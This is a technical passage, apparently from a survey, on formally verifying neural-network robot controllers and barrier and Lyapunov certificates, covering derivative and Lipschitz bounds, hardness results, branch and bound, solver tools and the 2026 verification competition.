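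Vertovec and colleagues set $\eta = \tfrac12$ throughout for simplicity, though they note that a program could optimise it. On large regions the linear bounds are usually too loose to determine whether the required bound holds, so the method also splits the region, which the next section covers.

### ReLU networks

The derivative of ReLU jumps from 0 to 1. If a neuron's input stays positive throughout the box, its slope is exactly 1, and if the input stays negative, its slope is exactly 0, so bounding the slope of these neurons loses no precision. The other neurons are called *unstable*. Their slope takes both values in the box, and the usual bounds on it are the constants 0 and 1.

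In *Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions with Symbolic Derivative Bounds Propagation*, Hu, Yang and colleagues (2024) used the constant limits on every ReLU slope to derive constant limits on the network's gradient. The barrier condition multiplies this gradient by the dynamics, which their program bounds between linear functions of the state. A constant times a linear function is still linear, so the product needs no McCormick inequalities and its bound still varies with the state. Earlier verifiers used intervals for both factors, so their bounds did not vary with the state.

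The price is that constant limits on the gradient cannot follow $x$ as the tilted line did for tanh. An example from the paper shows the effect. The barrier function is

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(\sqrt2\,x_1 + x_2) + \mathrm{ReLU}(\sqrt2\,x_1 - x_2) - 0.05,$$

with $x_1$ between −0.1 and 0 and $x_2$ between −0.1 and 0.1. Both neurons are unstable. If a program considers them separately, the derivative with respect to $x_1$ can be anything from 0 to $2\sqrt2 = 2.83$. But the two inputs add up to $2\sqrt2\,x_1$, which is never positive in this box, so the neurons are never active together and the true maximum is 1.41. Hu and colleagues give the tighter figure because they define their limits as the exact extremes over the box. In a network with many unstable neurons, finding those extremes is the original problem again.

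They tested the method on three robot models whose barrier functions had hidden layers of 16, 64 and 16 neurons. They measured the share of boxes along the boundary of the safe set for which the program could prove the barrier condition. For a Dubins car, a simple vehicle model with three state variables, the share was 73% in one typical setting, compared with 49% for the better of two interval-based methods. For a quadrotor moving in a vertical plane, with six state variables, the shares were 38% and 32%.

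### Exact slope ranges for smooth activations

Smooth networks need a different improvement, because a verifier can lose accuracy inside a single neuron. CROWN, the standard form of linear bound propagation, bounds the activation function above and below with lines. According to *Efficient Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions with Smooth Nonlinear Activations* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), it then computes bounds on the derivative from those lines.

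For example, on the interval from 0 to 1, the tangent to tanh at the midpoint lies above the curve and reaches 0.855 at the right end, where tanh is 0.762. Since the derivative is $1-\tanh^2$, a program that uses only this tangent as its upper bound on tanh gets a lower bound on the derivative of $1 - 0.855^2 = 0.27$, while the true minimum is 0.42.

LightCROWN, by Zhang and colleagues, bounds the derivatives directly. The derivative of tanh peaks at zero and falls on both sides. Its smallest value on an interval is therefore at the end farther from zero. Its largest value is 1 if the interval contains zero, and otherwise the value at the nearer end. For other smooth activations, LightCROWN also checks the few points inside the interval where the derivative has a local maximum or minimum. This gives the exact range of each neuron's activation derivative over its interval. A backward pass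 then multiplies these ranges by the weights, layer by layer, using interval arithmetic.

LightCROWN would not improve the lower limit of −1.16 for the two-tanh network, because the interval calculation already used the exact range of each neuron's derivative, 0.42 to 1. LightCROWN removes the looseness within each neuron, but the looseness here comes from combining the neurons, and well-chosen lines reduce it.

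The benchmarks were barrier functions with a single hidden layer of tanh neurons, with 6 neurons for an inverted pendulum, 64 for a Dubins car and 8 for a planar quadrotor. Some networks were trained normally, while others were also trained on the worst state disturbances that a search could find (adversarial training). The parameter $\alpha$ comes from the barrier condition, and larger values make this test stricter. The table shows the percentage of boundary boxes that each method could verify.

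| System | Training | $\alpha$ | CROWN | LightCROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, 2 states | adversarial | 0 | 99.2 | 99.3 |
| Dubins car, 3 states | ordinary | 0 | 83.4 | 86.0 |
| Dubins car, 3 states | ordinary | 0.1 | 50.5 | 47.9 |
| Dubins car, 3 states | adversarial | 0 | 75.6 | 90.5 |
| Quadrotor, 6 states | ordinary | 0 | 48.8 | 71.2 |
| Quadrotor, 6 states | adversarial | 0 | 37.5 | 92.8 |
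| Quadrotor, 6 states | adversarial | 0.5 | 13.6 | 44.7 |

The gain is largest for the quadrotor with adversarial training, where the running time also fell from 1,503 to 903 seconds. In a separate test on the Dubins car with 128 neurons and $\alpha = 0.5$, LightCROWN verified 78% of the boxes, compared with 53% for CROWN.

In the third row, LightCROWN proves fewer boxes than CROWN, which is odd because Zhang and colleagues prove that its slope ranges are never wider than CROWN's. A tighter upper limit passes every test that a looser one passes, so LightCROWN should prove at least as many boxes. They attribute the result to LightCROWN's limits clustering just below zero and then failing when $\alpha$ adds a margin. That cannot be the reason if each of those limits is at least as tight as CROWN's for the same box. The two programs probably differ in something besides the slope ranges, which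 makes it harder to attribute all of the gains in the other rows to the slope ranges.

A barrier function is valid only if its condition holds along the whole boundary, so even 99.3% does not certify the pendulum. The program also finds the boundary by evaluating the barrier function at the corners of a grid, and it keeps a box only if the signs at its corners differ. It would miss a boundary that enters and leaves through the same side of a box, because the corner signs would all match. Proven bounds on the barrier function's value over each discarded box would prevent such misses.

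### A matrix inequality for the Lipschitz constant

The Lipschitz constant bounds the whole Jacobian with one number. For the two-tanh network, multiplying the layers' norms gives a bound of $\sqrt5 \times \sqrt5 = 5$. LipSDP, a 2019 method, gives a tighter bound by considering all the neurons together in one semidefinite program.

It needs only one fact about the activation function, the *slope restriction*. For any two inputs $v$ and $w$,

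$$\alpha \ \le\ \frac{\sigma(v)-\sigma(w)}{v-w} \ \le\ \beta .$$

Here $\alpha$ is the lower slope limit and has nothing to do with the barrier parameter. For ReLU and tanh, $\alpha = 0$ and $\beta = 1$. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* describes such activation functions as gradients of convex functions. Write $\Delta$ for the difference between two runs of the network on different inputs. The restriction then becomes a quadratic inequality for each neuron:

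$$\Delta\sigma_i\,(\Delta\sigma_i - \Delta v_i) \ \le\ 0 .$$

Xu and Sivaranjani (2025), in *ECLipsE-Gen-Local*, state the resulting condition for any number of layers. With one hidden layer, the program looks for a diagonal matrix $\Lambda$ with non-negative entries $\lambda_i$ and the largest number $F$ for which

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} I & -\tfrac12 W_1^\top\Lambda \\ -\tfrac12\Lambda W_1 & \Lambda - F\,W_2^\top W_2 \end{pmatrix}$$

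has no negative eigenvalue. The Lipschitz constant is then at most $1/\sqrt F$. To see why, multiply $M$ from both sides by the vector $(\Delta x, \Delta\sigma)$. The result cannot be negative, so

$$\|\Delta x\|^2 - F\,\|\Delta f\|^2 + \sum_i \lambda_i\,\Delta\sigma_i(\Delta\sigma_i - \Delta v_i) \ \ge\ 0 .$$

By the slope restriction the sum is never positive, so $\|\Delta f\|^2 \le \|\Delta x\|^2/F$.

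The two-tanh network is small enough to check by hand. Its weights are $W_1 = (1,2)^\top$ and $W_2 = (2,-1)$. With $\lambda_1 = 2$, $\lambda_2 = \tfrac12$ and $F = \tfrac14$,

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 & -\tfrac12\\ -1 & 1 & \tfrac12\\ -\tfrac12 & \tfrac12 & \tfrac14\end{pmatrix} = vv^\top, \qquad v = \begin{pmatrix}1\\-1\\-\tfrac12\end{pmatrix}.$$

A matrix of the form $vv^\top$ has no negative eigenvalue, so the Lipschitz constant is at most 2. The true value over all inputs is about 1.53.

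The limit of 2 is *global* because it uses only the fact that tanh has a slope between 0 and 1 at every input. A *local* bound uses the narrower range of slopes inside the region. On the interval from 0 to 1, both neurons have slopes between 0.42 and 1, and the same method gives 1.16, which is the exact local constant. But a Lipschitz constant of 1.16 also allows a slope of −1.16, so it is not enough to prove that the slope stays above −1.

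### Deep networks and small regions

According to *ECLipsE* (2024), the work of solving one large semidefinite program for a network with $n$ hidden layers of $m$ neurons grows like $n^4m^4$. Each layer's block in the program's matrix is coupled only to the blocks of neighbouring layers, so ECLipsE can eliminate the layers one by one. It solves a small program for each layer and passes a single matrix to the next. The work then grows like $nm^4$, which is smaller by a factor of 216,000 for 60 layers. A faster version replaces each small program with a formula, and its work grows like $nm^3$. Choosing $\Lambda$ one layer at a time can give a looser bound than choosing all of it at once.

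Xu and Sivaranjani added local information to this scheme. Their region is a ball of radius $r$ around a point $c$. At each layer, the matrix passed on so far gives a Lipschitz constant $L_j$ for the input $v_j$ of every neuron, which therefore stays within

$$v_j(c) - L_j r \ \le\ v_j \ \le\ v_j(c) + L_j r .$$

The program computes the neuron's slope range on this interval and uses it in the next small program. It can also bound the effect of one chosen input on one chosen output, such as how strongly a motor command depends on a particular measurement.

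The paper's printed rule for the largest slope of tanh is wrong when the interval contains zero. For inputs from −1 to 1, it gives 0.42 instead of 1. With that value for the second neuron, even interval arithmetic would appear to prove that the slope of the two-tanh network is never negative. The reported experiments used other activation functions.

Those experiments covered random networks with up to 70 layers. In one 40-layer case, the local bound was more than ten million times smaller than the one from LipSDP, which could finish only by splitting the network into parts. Gaps this large occur when a network is almost flat inside the chosen ball but the global bound has to allow for steep slopes elsewhere. In a 30-layer example, the product of norms was $3 \times 10^{10}$ and the slope at the centre was 0.0015. The local bound came close to that slope once the ball was small enough. In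 a more realistic test, on a trained network with three hidden layers that recognises handwritten digits, the local bounds guaranteed the network's answers within a radius 6.1 times as large, on average, as the product of norms did.

Robot controllers tend to be shallow, so depth is rarely the obstacle. The quadcopter network from the opening section gives a matrix with only 15 + 64 + 32 = 111 rows. The shape of the region matters more for that network. The smallest ball that contains a 15-dimensional cube has a radius 3.9 times half the cube's width, so it includes many states outside the region of interest.

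Recent work also uses these bounds in proofs about the closed loop. *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems* (2026) uses ECLipsE and its variants, whose memory use does not grow with depth, to build stability conditions for networks in feedback.

### The exact constant is hard to compute

These relaxations are used because computing a network's exact Lipschitz constant is NP-hard. *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks* (2018) proves this even for ReLU networks with one hidden layer.

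Even approximating a network's Lipschitz constant over an input region is hard in general. *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU Networks* (2020) shows that, for two common ways of measuring distance, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee an estimate within a factor of about $d^{1-c}$ for any constant $c > 0$, where $d$ is the length of the network's description. The result assumes the exponential time hypothesis, a standard conjecture that certain logic problems take exponential time.

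The problem remains hard for deep networks even when they have few inputs. *APX-Hardness of Computing Lipschitz Constants for Multi-Parametric Quadratic Programs* (2026) proves that even with a single input, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee an approximation ratio below 22/21 unless P = NP. A deep network can split one interval into exponentially many linear pieces.

The obvious exact method for a ReLU network is to list all its linear pieces and compute the slope on each. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025) shows that, under the exponential time hypothesis, essentially no faster method works in every case. Listing is feasible for small networks, such as one with two inputs and one hidden layer of 64 neurons, which has at most 2,081 pieces. The quadcopter's 96 hidden neurons allow up to $2^{96} \approx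 8 \times 10^{28}$ combinations of active and inactive neurons, although many may never occur.

These are worst-case results, and a particular trained network may be much easier. *The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias* (2026) lists several exact methods based on mixed-integer programming or branch and bound, all of which can take exponential time. Froese and colleagues show that one version of the Lipschitz constant takes polynomial time to compute for input-convex networks. For general ReLU networks, however, a verifier that always finishes quickly must sometimes give loose bounds.

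### When a bound proves nothing

In the two-tanh example, interval arithmetic gives a lower limit of −1.16 on the slope, a value that the relaxation allows but the network never reaches. This limit is too low to prove either the true claim that the slope stays above −1 or the false claim that it stays above −0.4. An inconclusive bound is therefore no evidence that the controller is unsafe.

The LightCROWN benchmarks show how large this effect can be. For the quadrotor with adversarial training, CROWN left 62.5% of the boxes unproved and LightCROWN left 7.2% on the same network. At least 55% of the boxes therefore satisfied the barrier condition although CROWN could not prove it. Yet the published LightCROWN algorithm returns "UNSAFE" if any box is still unproved after the last permitted split, and Zhang and colleagues describe such a box as a place where the condition is violated. The correct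 verdict is "unknown", the label that Hu and colleagues use.

The point $x = 0.6$ is a counterexample to the requirement of −0.4, since the slope there is −0.50. Vertovec and colleagues search for counterexamples with the opposite bounds. If the upper bound on the barrier condition is negative at some state, the condition fails there. Hu and colleagues sampled states to look for violations, which also gave them an upper limit on the share of boxes that any sound verifier could certify.

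If the program finds neither a proof nor a counterexample, it needs tighter bounds. For example, the slope of the two-tanh network stays above −0.6, but on the undivided interval even the best pair of lines gives a lower bound of −0.62, which is too loose to prove it.

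## Splitting the region until the verifier reaches an answer

Bounds are tighter on smaller intervals, so when a bound over the whole region is inconclusive, a verifier can cut the region into pieces and bound each one. The standard procedure for this is *branch and bound*.

Let $g(x)$ be the function that must not be negative. For the claim that the slope of the two-tanh network stays above −0.6, this is $g(x) = f'(x) + 0.6$. The program keeps a list of pieces that still lack a proof. At first the list contains only the whole region. The program then repeats four steps:

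1. Take a piece from the list and compute a lower bound on $g$ that holds throughout it.
2. If the bound is at least zero, accept the piece.
3. Otherwise, evaluate $g$ at one or more points of the piece. If a value is negative, that point is a counterexample, and the program stops with the verdict "refuted".
4. If no value is negative, cut the piece in two and put both halves on the list.

An empty list means that the accepted pieces cover the region, which proves the property. If time runs out first, the verdict is "unknown".

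Step 1 can use any sound bound. The table shows the whole run with interval arithmetic, the crudest choice. On the left half, for example, the first term of the slope is at least 1.57 and the second is at most 2, so the slope is at least −0.43.

| Piece | Lower bound on the slope | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | −1.16 | split |
| 0 to 0.5 | −0.43 | accepted |
| 0.5 to 1 | −1.16 | split |
| 0.5 to 0.75 | −0.81 | split |
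| 0.75 to 1 | −0.73 | split |
| 0.5 to 0.625 | −0.62 | split |
| 0.625 to 0.75 | −0.69 | split |
| 0.75 to 0.875 | −0.56 | accepted |
| 0.875 to 1 | −0.35 | accepted |
| 0.5 to 0.5625 | −0.52 | accepted |
| 0.5625 to 0.625 | −0.58 | accepted |
| 0.625 to 0.6875 | −0.59 | accepted |
| 0.6875 to 0.75 | −0.55 | accepted |

The verifier computes 13 bounds to complete the proof and ends with seven accepted pieces. The narrowest pieces lie around and just to the right of the minimum at $x = 0.6$, while a single bound is enough for the whole left half. The verifier needs fewer steps to refute the false claim that the slope stays above −0.4, because the slope at the first midpoint, $x = 0.5$, is −0.43.

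Tighter bounds need fewer cuts. On the right half, these two lines enclose the terms well:

$$2\,s(x) \ \ge\ 2.332 - 1.52x, \qquad 2\,s(2x-1) \ \le\ 2.835 - 1.52x .$$

Their difference is −0.503, so one cut is enough to prove the claim. But good lines take longer to compute than intervals, so a verifier has to balance the time spent on each bound against the number of pieces.

With several inputs, the program must also choose which one to cut. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial for control engineers, describes two common rules. The first cuts the longest side of the box. The second uses the linear lower bound $a^\top x + b$ from step 1 and cuts the input for which $|a_i|$ times the side length is largest. Suppose a box is 2 wide in $x_1$ and 1 wide in $x_2$, and the lower bound is $0.1x_1 + 3x_2 - 1$. Across the box,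 the bound changes by 0.2 along $x_1$ and by 3 along $x_2$, so the second rule cuts $x_2$ even though that side is shorter. Li and colleagues often prefer this rule but note that it does not always help.

### When the splitting must stop

Let $m$ be the smallest value of $g$ on the region, and suppose that the computed bound on any piece of width $w$ is at most $Cw$ below the true minimum on that piece.

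If $m$ is positive, every piece narrower than $m/C$ passes, so the program ends with a proof. If $m$ is negative, $g$ is also negative in a small neighbourhood of its lowest point, because it is continuous. The pieces there never pass, so the program keeps cutting them until a test point falls inside the neighbourhood, provided it doesn't postpone any piece forever. The program can run forever only if $m = 0$, when the property is true but has no margin.

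In the example, the lowest slope is −0.499, so $m = 0.101$. For a piece of width $w$, the interval bound is at most $1.54w$ too low, because the first term of the slope never changes faster than 1.54 per unit of $x$. Every piece narrower than 0.065 must therefore pass, and the run indeed never cut a piece of width 1/16.

The polynomial speed curve from the section on kernel models is a case without a margin. Its slope, $v'(d) = 2d - d^2$, is zero at $d = 0$ and never negative between 0 and 2 m. On the piece from 0 to $w$, interval arithmetic gives a lower bound of $0 - w^2$, which is negative however small $w$ is, so the program would keep cutting the leftmost piece forever. If an engineer writes the same slope as $d\,(2-d)$, interval arithmetic proves the property without any cuts, but a neural network has no such factors. The usual remedy is to prove a slightly weaker claim, such as $v'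 \ge -0.001$. This claim holds with a margin, and the leftmost piece passes once it is narrower than 3 cm.

Smaller margins can also require many more pieces. With interval bounds, halving the margin means each piece must be half as wide, so with six inputs the worst case has $2^6 = 64$ times as many pieces. The error of linear bounds on a smooth network shrinks with the square of the width, so halving the margin multiplies the worst case by only $2^3 = 8$.

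The slopes of ReLU networks can break the argument altogether, because bounds on them need not tighten as the pieces shrink. The network

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(x) - \tfrac12\,\mathrm{ReLU}(2x)$$

is zero everywhere, and so is its slope. But in any piece with $x = 0$ in its interior, both neurons switch, and a program that bounds them separately finds slopes from −1 to 1. If the region runs from −1 to 2, repeated halving never places a cut exactly at zero. The program can therefore never prove that the slope stays above −0.5, despite a margin of 0.5. Splitting on the neurons instead, into an "active" and an "inactive" case for each, leaves only finitely many cases. Several exact methods work this way.

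### Satisfiability solvers and mixed-integer programs

A satisfiability solver searches for a state that violates the property. If it can show that none exists, it returns UNSAT, for "unsatisfiable", which proves that the property holds. When all the expressions are polynomials, a solver such as Z3 can in principle always decide exactly whether a violating state exists. Networks with tanh and robots with rotating joints involve non-polynomial functions, for which many researchers use dReal.

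dReal has two verdicts, UNSAT and δ-SAT, where δ is a numerical tolerance that the user sets. As Ren, Xue and colleagues, in *Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates*, explain, UNSAT proves the property, but δ-SAT does not necessarily refute it. It means that a violation exists once the constraints are loosened by δ. Suppose the claim is that the slope of the two-tanh network never falls below −0.5, which is true by a margin of 0.001. With δ = 0.01, dReal may return δ-SAT because the slope at $x = 0.6$ is below −0.49. With δ = 0.0005 it has to return UNSAT, since no slope is below −0.4995. On a bounded region, the tolerance guarantees that dReal eventually stops even if the margin is zero. In exchange, one of its two verdicts is ambiguous, so dReal is not complete in the sense used here.

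For ReLU networks, an engineer can instead write the question as a *mixed-integer program*, an optimisation problem in which some unknowns must be whole numbers. Each neuron gets an unknown $a$ that is 1 when the neuron is active and 0 when it is not, so $a$ is also the neuron's slope. For the two-neuron speed ramp $\mathrm{ReLU}(d-0.5) - \mathrm{ReLU}(d-1.5)$ on the interval from 0 to 2 m, the constraints are

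$$-0.5\,(1-a_1) \le d - 0.5 \le 1.5\,a_1, \qquad -1.5\,(1-a_2) \le d - 1.5 \le 0.5\,a_2 .$$

In the first pair, $a_1 = 1$ forces $d$ to be at least 0.5, and $a_1 = 0$ forces it to be at most 0.5. The second pair does the same for $a_2$, with 1.5 in place of 0.5. The solver minimises the slope, $a_1 - a_2$. A slope of −1 would need $a_1 = 0$ and $a_2 = 1$, so $d$ would have to be both at most 0.5 and at least 1.5, which is impossible. The minimum is therefore 0, which proves that the ramp never falls. The simple verifier in the opening section could not prove this.

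Mixed-integer solvers also use branch and bound, but they branch on the values of $a$. With $k$ unstable neurons there can be up to $2^k$ cases, and in deeper networks the solver also needs extra unknowns for the products of slopes. If the robot's dynamics are nonlinear, they must first be enclosed between piecewise linear functions, so the result is no longer exact. Vertovec and colleagues say that both satisfiability solvers and mixed-integer programs scale poorly with network size. Mixed-integer programs remain useful on smaller networks. According to Ladner and colleagues, α,β-CROWN combines them with its own tight bounds on each neuron's input, which reduce the number of neurons that still need an $a$.

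### Walking along the boundary of a ReLU barrier function

A ReLU network is linear on each of finitely many polyhedra, and the opening condition for safety concerns only the boundary of the safe set, where $h = 0$. An exact method can therefore list the linear pieces that the boundary crosses and ignore all the others. Ren and colleagues prove a condition that makes this efficient. Let $w_i$ be the gradient of $h$ on piece $i$, and let $\dot x = f_c(x)$ be the closed-loop motion. Then the robot never leaves the set $h \ge 0$ if and only if

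$$w_i^\top f_c(x) \ \ge\ 0 \quad \text{at every boundary point } x \text{ of piece } i,$$

for every piece that the boundary passes through or shares a whole face with. Pieces that it touches only at a corner or an edge don't count. (The theorem assumes that the set has no infinitely thin parts and that $h$ is positive exactly in its interior.)

The new condition uses only gradients from inside the pieces, so it doesn't require choosing a slope for the ReLU at its kink. An exact method from 2023 also avoided this choice, but it had to examine every combination of pieces that meet on the boundary. Where ten pieces meet, there can be 1,023 combinations, whereas the new condition needs at most ten checks.

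The program finds the pieces by walking along the boundary:

1. Pick a point with $h > 0$ and one with $h < 0$, and halve the segment between them until it is very short. The boundary crosses it, so a piece near it is the starting point.
2. Find the faces of this piece that the boundary meets, and step through each of them into the neighbouring piece.
3. Repeat for every new piece until no more turn up.

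If the boundary is connected, this finds all the relevant pieces. On each piece, the program minimises $w_i^\top f_c(x)$. For linear dynamics, this is a linear program and can be solved exactly. For nonlinear dynamics, an optimiser first searches for a negative value, which would be a counterexample, and dReal then tries to prove that none exists. Although the condition is exact, dReal can still return an inconclusive δ-SAT.

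That did not happen in the experiments. The method reached a verdict on all 24 trained barrier functions, proving 17 and refuting 7. So nearly a third of these trained certificates were false. The 2023 method proved five of them, all for a system with two state variables, and otherwise returned "unknown" or ran out of memory. Even its five proofs hold only if the optimiser found the true minimum every time. These are some of the longer runs of the new method, with one short run for comparison:

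| System | States | Hidden layers | Verdict | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arch3 | 2 | 96–96 | refuted | 13 min |
| Complex | 3 | 96–96 | proved | 5.5 h |
| Linear4d | 4 | 24–24 | refuted | 6.3 h |
| Decay | 6 | 8–8 | proved | 6 min |
| Decay | 6 | 12–12 | refuted | 8.6 h |

For the six-state system, increasing the number of neurons from 16 to 24 multiplied the time by 89. Listing pieces exactly is practical for barrier functions with a few dozen neurons, or a few hundred if the robot has only two or three state variables.

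### Three million simplices for a cart and a pole

Vertovec and colleagues combine splitting with the linear derivative bounds from the previous section. They divide the region into simplices (triangles in two dimensions, tetrahedra in three) instead of boxes, mainly because the barrier condition mixes the state variables, which makes cuts parallel to the axes less effective. A simplex also has fewer corners than a box, 5 compared with 16 in four dimensions, so finding the minimum of a linear bound takes fewer evaluations.

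For each simplex, the program first bounds the barrier function. If the upper bound is negative, the simplex lies outside the certified set and needs no further check. Otherwise, any part of the unsafe set inside the simplex counts against the certificate, and the program bounds the barrier condition from below and above in the safe part. A lower bound of at least zero proves the condition there. If the program finds neither a proof nor a violation, it cuts the simplex in half across its longest edge and checks both halves. The graphics card processes many simplices at once.

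The method proved that all six of its benchmark barrier functions, which use tanh, are valid. The region counts in this table include regions that the program later split.

| Benchmark | States | Hidden layers | Regions | Time | dReal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barrier 2 | 2 | 64–64 | 1,432 | 1.66 s | 635 s |
| 2D-Control | 2 | 64–64–8 | 4,608 | 5.86 s | – |
| Darboux | 2 | 128–256–128 | 9,142 | 145 s | timed out |
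| Cart-Pole | 4 | 64–64 | 3,026,098 | 2,147 s | – |

Barrier 2 is a mathematical test system with an exponential and a sine in its dynamics, and its state must avoid a disc. Darboux is a polynomial system on which certain searches for polynomial barrier functions fail below degree 6. Two other benchmarks, including Cart-Pole, have a command to choose and no dReal result. In Cart-Pole, a force of up to 10 N must keep a cart carrying a hinged pole within 2 m of the centre. The last two benchmarks, Barrier 3 with two states and Barrier 4 with three, also use 64–64 networks. Their proofs took 6 and 25 seconds, while dReal needed 30 minutes for one of them and timed out on the other.

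On Barrier 2, the splitting method was 383 times as fast as dReal on the same trained network. Some of this advantage comes from running on a graphics card, which dReal does not use, though the card was a modest GTX 1060 with 6 GB of memory.

The two hardest cases were slow for different reasons. Darboux took 16 milliseconds per region because its network is large. Cart-Pole took only 0.7 milliseconds per region, but with four state variables it needed over three million regions. A faster card helps with both, but only tighter bounds or a larger margin would reduce the number of regions.

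A formula in the paper casts some doubt on the results for the two benchmarks with a command. Suppose the force can be anything from −10 to 10 N and the program has only established that $L_g h$, the effect of the force on the barrier function, lies between −1 and 1. No force helps if $L_g h$ is zero, so the program must assume that the command contributes nothing. The printed formula instead multiplies both extremes of the force by the lower limit, −1, and takes the larger product, which gives a contribution of 10. A program written from this formula could certify a false barrier function, so whether the Cart-Pole proof is valid depends on how the published code handles this step.

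### A slope bound in a dozen lines of Python

An engineer can now check a derivative property without programming any of these bounds. α,β-CROWN works on a *computation graph*, a function written as a chain of elementary operations such as addition, multiplication, tanh and sine. The user writes the function in PyTorch, a common library for neural networks. Following the pattern in the tutorial, the claim that a trained network `net` has a slope above −0.6 from 0 to 1 looks like this, leaving out the import lines:

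```python
class Slope(nn.Module):
    def forward(self, x):
        x = x.clone().requires_grad_(True)
        return JacobianOP.apply(net(x), x).squeeze(1)

x, y = input_vars(1), output_vars(1)
solver = ABCrownSolver(Slope(), x, y)
claim = IOConstraints(
    input_vars=x, output_vars=y,
    input_constraints=(x >= 0.0) & (x <= 1.0),
    output_constraints=(y[0] > -0.6))
print(solver.verify(constraints=claim).status)
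```

`JacobianOP` is a placeholder for the derivative. The tool applies the chain rule backwards through `net` and adds a node to the graph for each local derivative. The derivative is then an output of the larger graph, and the tool can bound it like any other output. It first searches for a counterexample by gradient descent from many starting points. If it finds none, it tries a single bound over the whole region. If that is inconclusive, it splits the region and processes tens of thousands of pieces at a time on a graphics card. It prints the status as "verified", "falsified" or "unknown".

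The tool accepts only boxes as input regions, which is awkward for certificates. A Lyapunov function $V$ should fall on the set where it is below some level $c_2$, and this set is rarely a box. In addition, $V$ stops falling at the goal, so the condition has no margin there and splitting might never finish. Li and colleagues solve both problems by rewriting the condition with "or". At every point of a surrounding box, at least one of these must hold:

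$$\dot V(x) \le -\kappa V(x), \qquad V(x) > c_2, \qquad V(x) < c_1 ,$$

where $\kappa$ is positive and $c_1$ is a small positive level. The program accepts a piece as soon as one of the alternatives holds throughout it. The level $c_1$ cuts out the neighbourhood of the goal, so the proof shows that the robot gets close to the goal and stays close, but not that it converges to it.

The tutorial's discrete-time example uses a tolerance instead. It checks that each step takes $V$ to a value below $0.9\,V + 10^{-6}$. If the robot stays inside the box, this forces $V$ down towards $10^{-5}$ or less, but again not to zero.

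Barrier conditions have the same form, requiring that either $h(x) < 0$ or the best available command satisfies the barrier inequality. The inequality is linear in the command, so the best command can be found at a corner of the permitted set. For four motors with independent limits, the tool has to compare 16 corners.

The tutorial's Lyapunov conditions for continuous time also require that the motion not point outwards wherever $V \le c_2$ at the edge of the box. Otherwise, the robot could leave the box and reach unchecked states. The formula that Vertovec and colleagues verify lacks this requirement, so it does not rule out the cart-pole leaving the examined range of angles and speeds.

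### Control problems in the 2026 competition

The annual verification competition grew from 8 teams in 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*) to 11 in 2026. Vibecheck, a newcomer from Stony Brook University, came second to α,β-CROWN. Its developers used Claude Code for two months, mostly with the model Opus 4.8, and the AI wrote most of the code.

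Several of the problem sets come from control:

- ACAS Xu contains 186 problems about 45 networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. In the original study, single problems took between seconds and days, and some never finished. The 2026 competition allowed 116 seconds for each.
- LSNC-ReLU has 80 problems about a Lyapunov function for a quadrotor moving in a vertical plane. Each concerns a randomly chosen ring $c_1 < V(x) < c_2$, and the time limit averages less than half a minute.
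- The cersyve set from the opening section has 12 problems, with about a minute and a half for each.
- LinearizeNN has 60 problems about a controller that steers a taxiing aircraft by camera. The question is whether its command stays within a fixed distance of a linear function of the state over a whole region.

These limits show that current tools can be expected to settle small control problems within minutes. They are weaker evidence about derivative bounds, because the networks in LSNC-ReLU and cersyve contain only ReLU and linear operations, and the properties concern the networks' outputs rather than their derivatives. In LSNC-ReLU, even the quadrotor's dynamics are a small ReLU network trained to approximate the real equations, so the verifiers don't have to handle sines and cosines.

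Shape constraints have also become easier to specify. The 2026 version of the competition's specification language can describe properties that involve two runs of the same network, which the older version could not. A user can now state monotonicity as "if $x \le y$, then $\pi(x) \le \pi(y)$", without mentioning a derivative. The new monotonic_acasxu set, with 50 problems, is available only in this version.

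Ladner and colleagues also tightened the rules for counterexamples, because a numerical tolerance had made them ambiguous in much the same way as dReal's δ-SAT. Before 2026, a counterexample counted even if it violated the property only within the tolerance. For a property with almost no margin, one tool could then give a proof and another a counterexample, and both could receive points. Since 2026, a counterexample's input must lie exactly inside the region. If the output violates the property only within a tolerance of $10^{-4}$, the tool still gets its points, but the result no longer counts as evidence against a tool that proved the property.

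Some results reported as proved in the competition are not backed by a proof. SobolBox, which placed twelfth, uses sampling and local optimisation to search for the extremes of a network's outputs, and reports that a property holds if none of the values it finds violates it. Its developer calls these results high-confidence but unsound.

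## Certifying the controller together with the robot's dynamics

To prove that a closed loop $\dot x = f(x, \pi(x))$ is stable, one has to show three things:

- At the goal, the controller issues exactly the command that keeps the robot at rest there.
- The Lyapunov function $V$ falls along the motion at every other state of some set.
- No trajectory that starts in this set leaves it.

The *region of attraction* is the set of all starting states from which the robot reaches the goal. A proof usually certifies only part of it.

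The controller must let the robot stay at rest at the goal, a requirement that is easy to overlook. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025) found in *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling* that two earlier methods do not enforce it. One published controller for a point mass commands an acceleration of 0.37 at the goal instead of zero. The mass cannot rest there, so no Lyapunov function can prove that the goal is stable.

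### A box that the robot can leave

A cart has position $p$ and velocity $w$, and its controller commands the acceleration $-p-w$. Take

$$V = 1.5p^2 + pw + w^2, \qquad\text{for which}\qquad \dot V = -p^2 - w^2 .$$

So $V$ falls everywhere except at the goal, and in particular in the box where $p$ and $w$ lie between −1 and 1. But a cart at $p = 1$ m moving outwards at 0.5 m/s travels 9 cm beyond the box before it turns back. If there is a wall 5 cm beyond the box, the cart hits it even though $V$ is falling.

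$V$ is like the height of the ground in a valley with a square fence around its lowest point. Someone who only walks downhill can still cross the fence, because downhill leads outwards in some places. But they can't cross a contour line from the lower side to the higher one, so if a closed contour line lies entirely inside the fence, anyone who starts within it stays within it.

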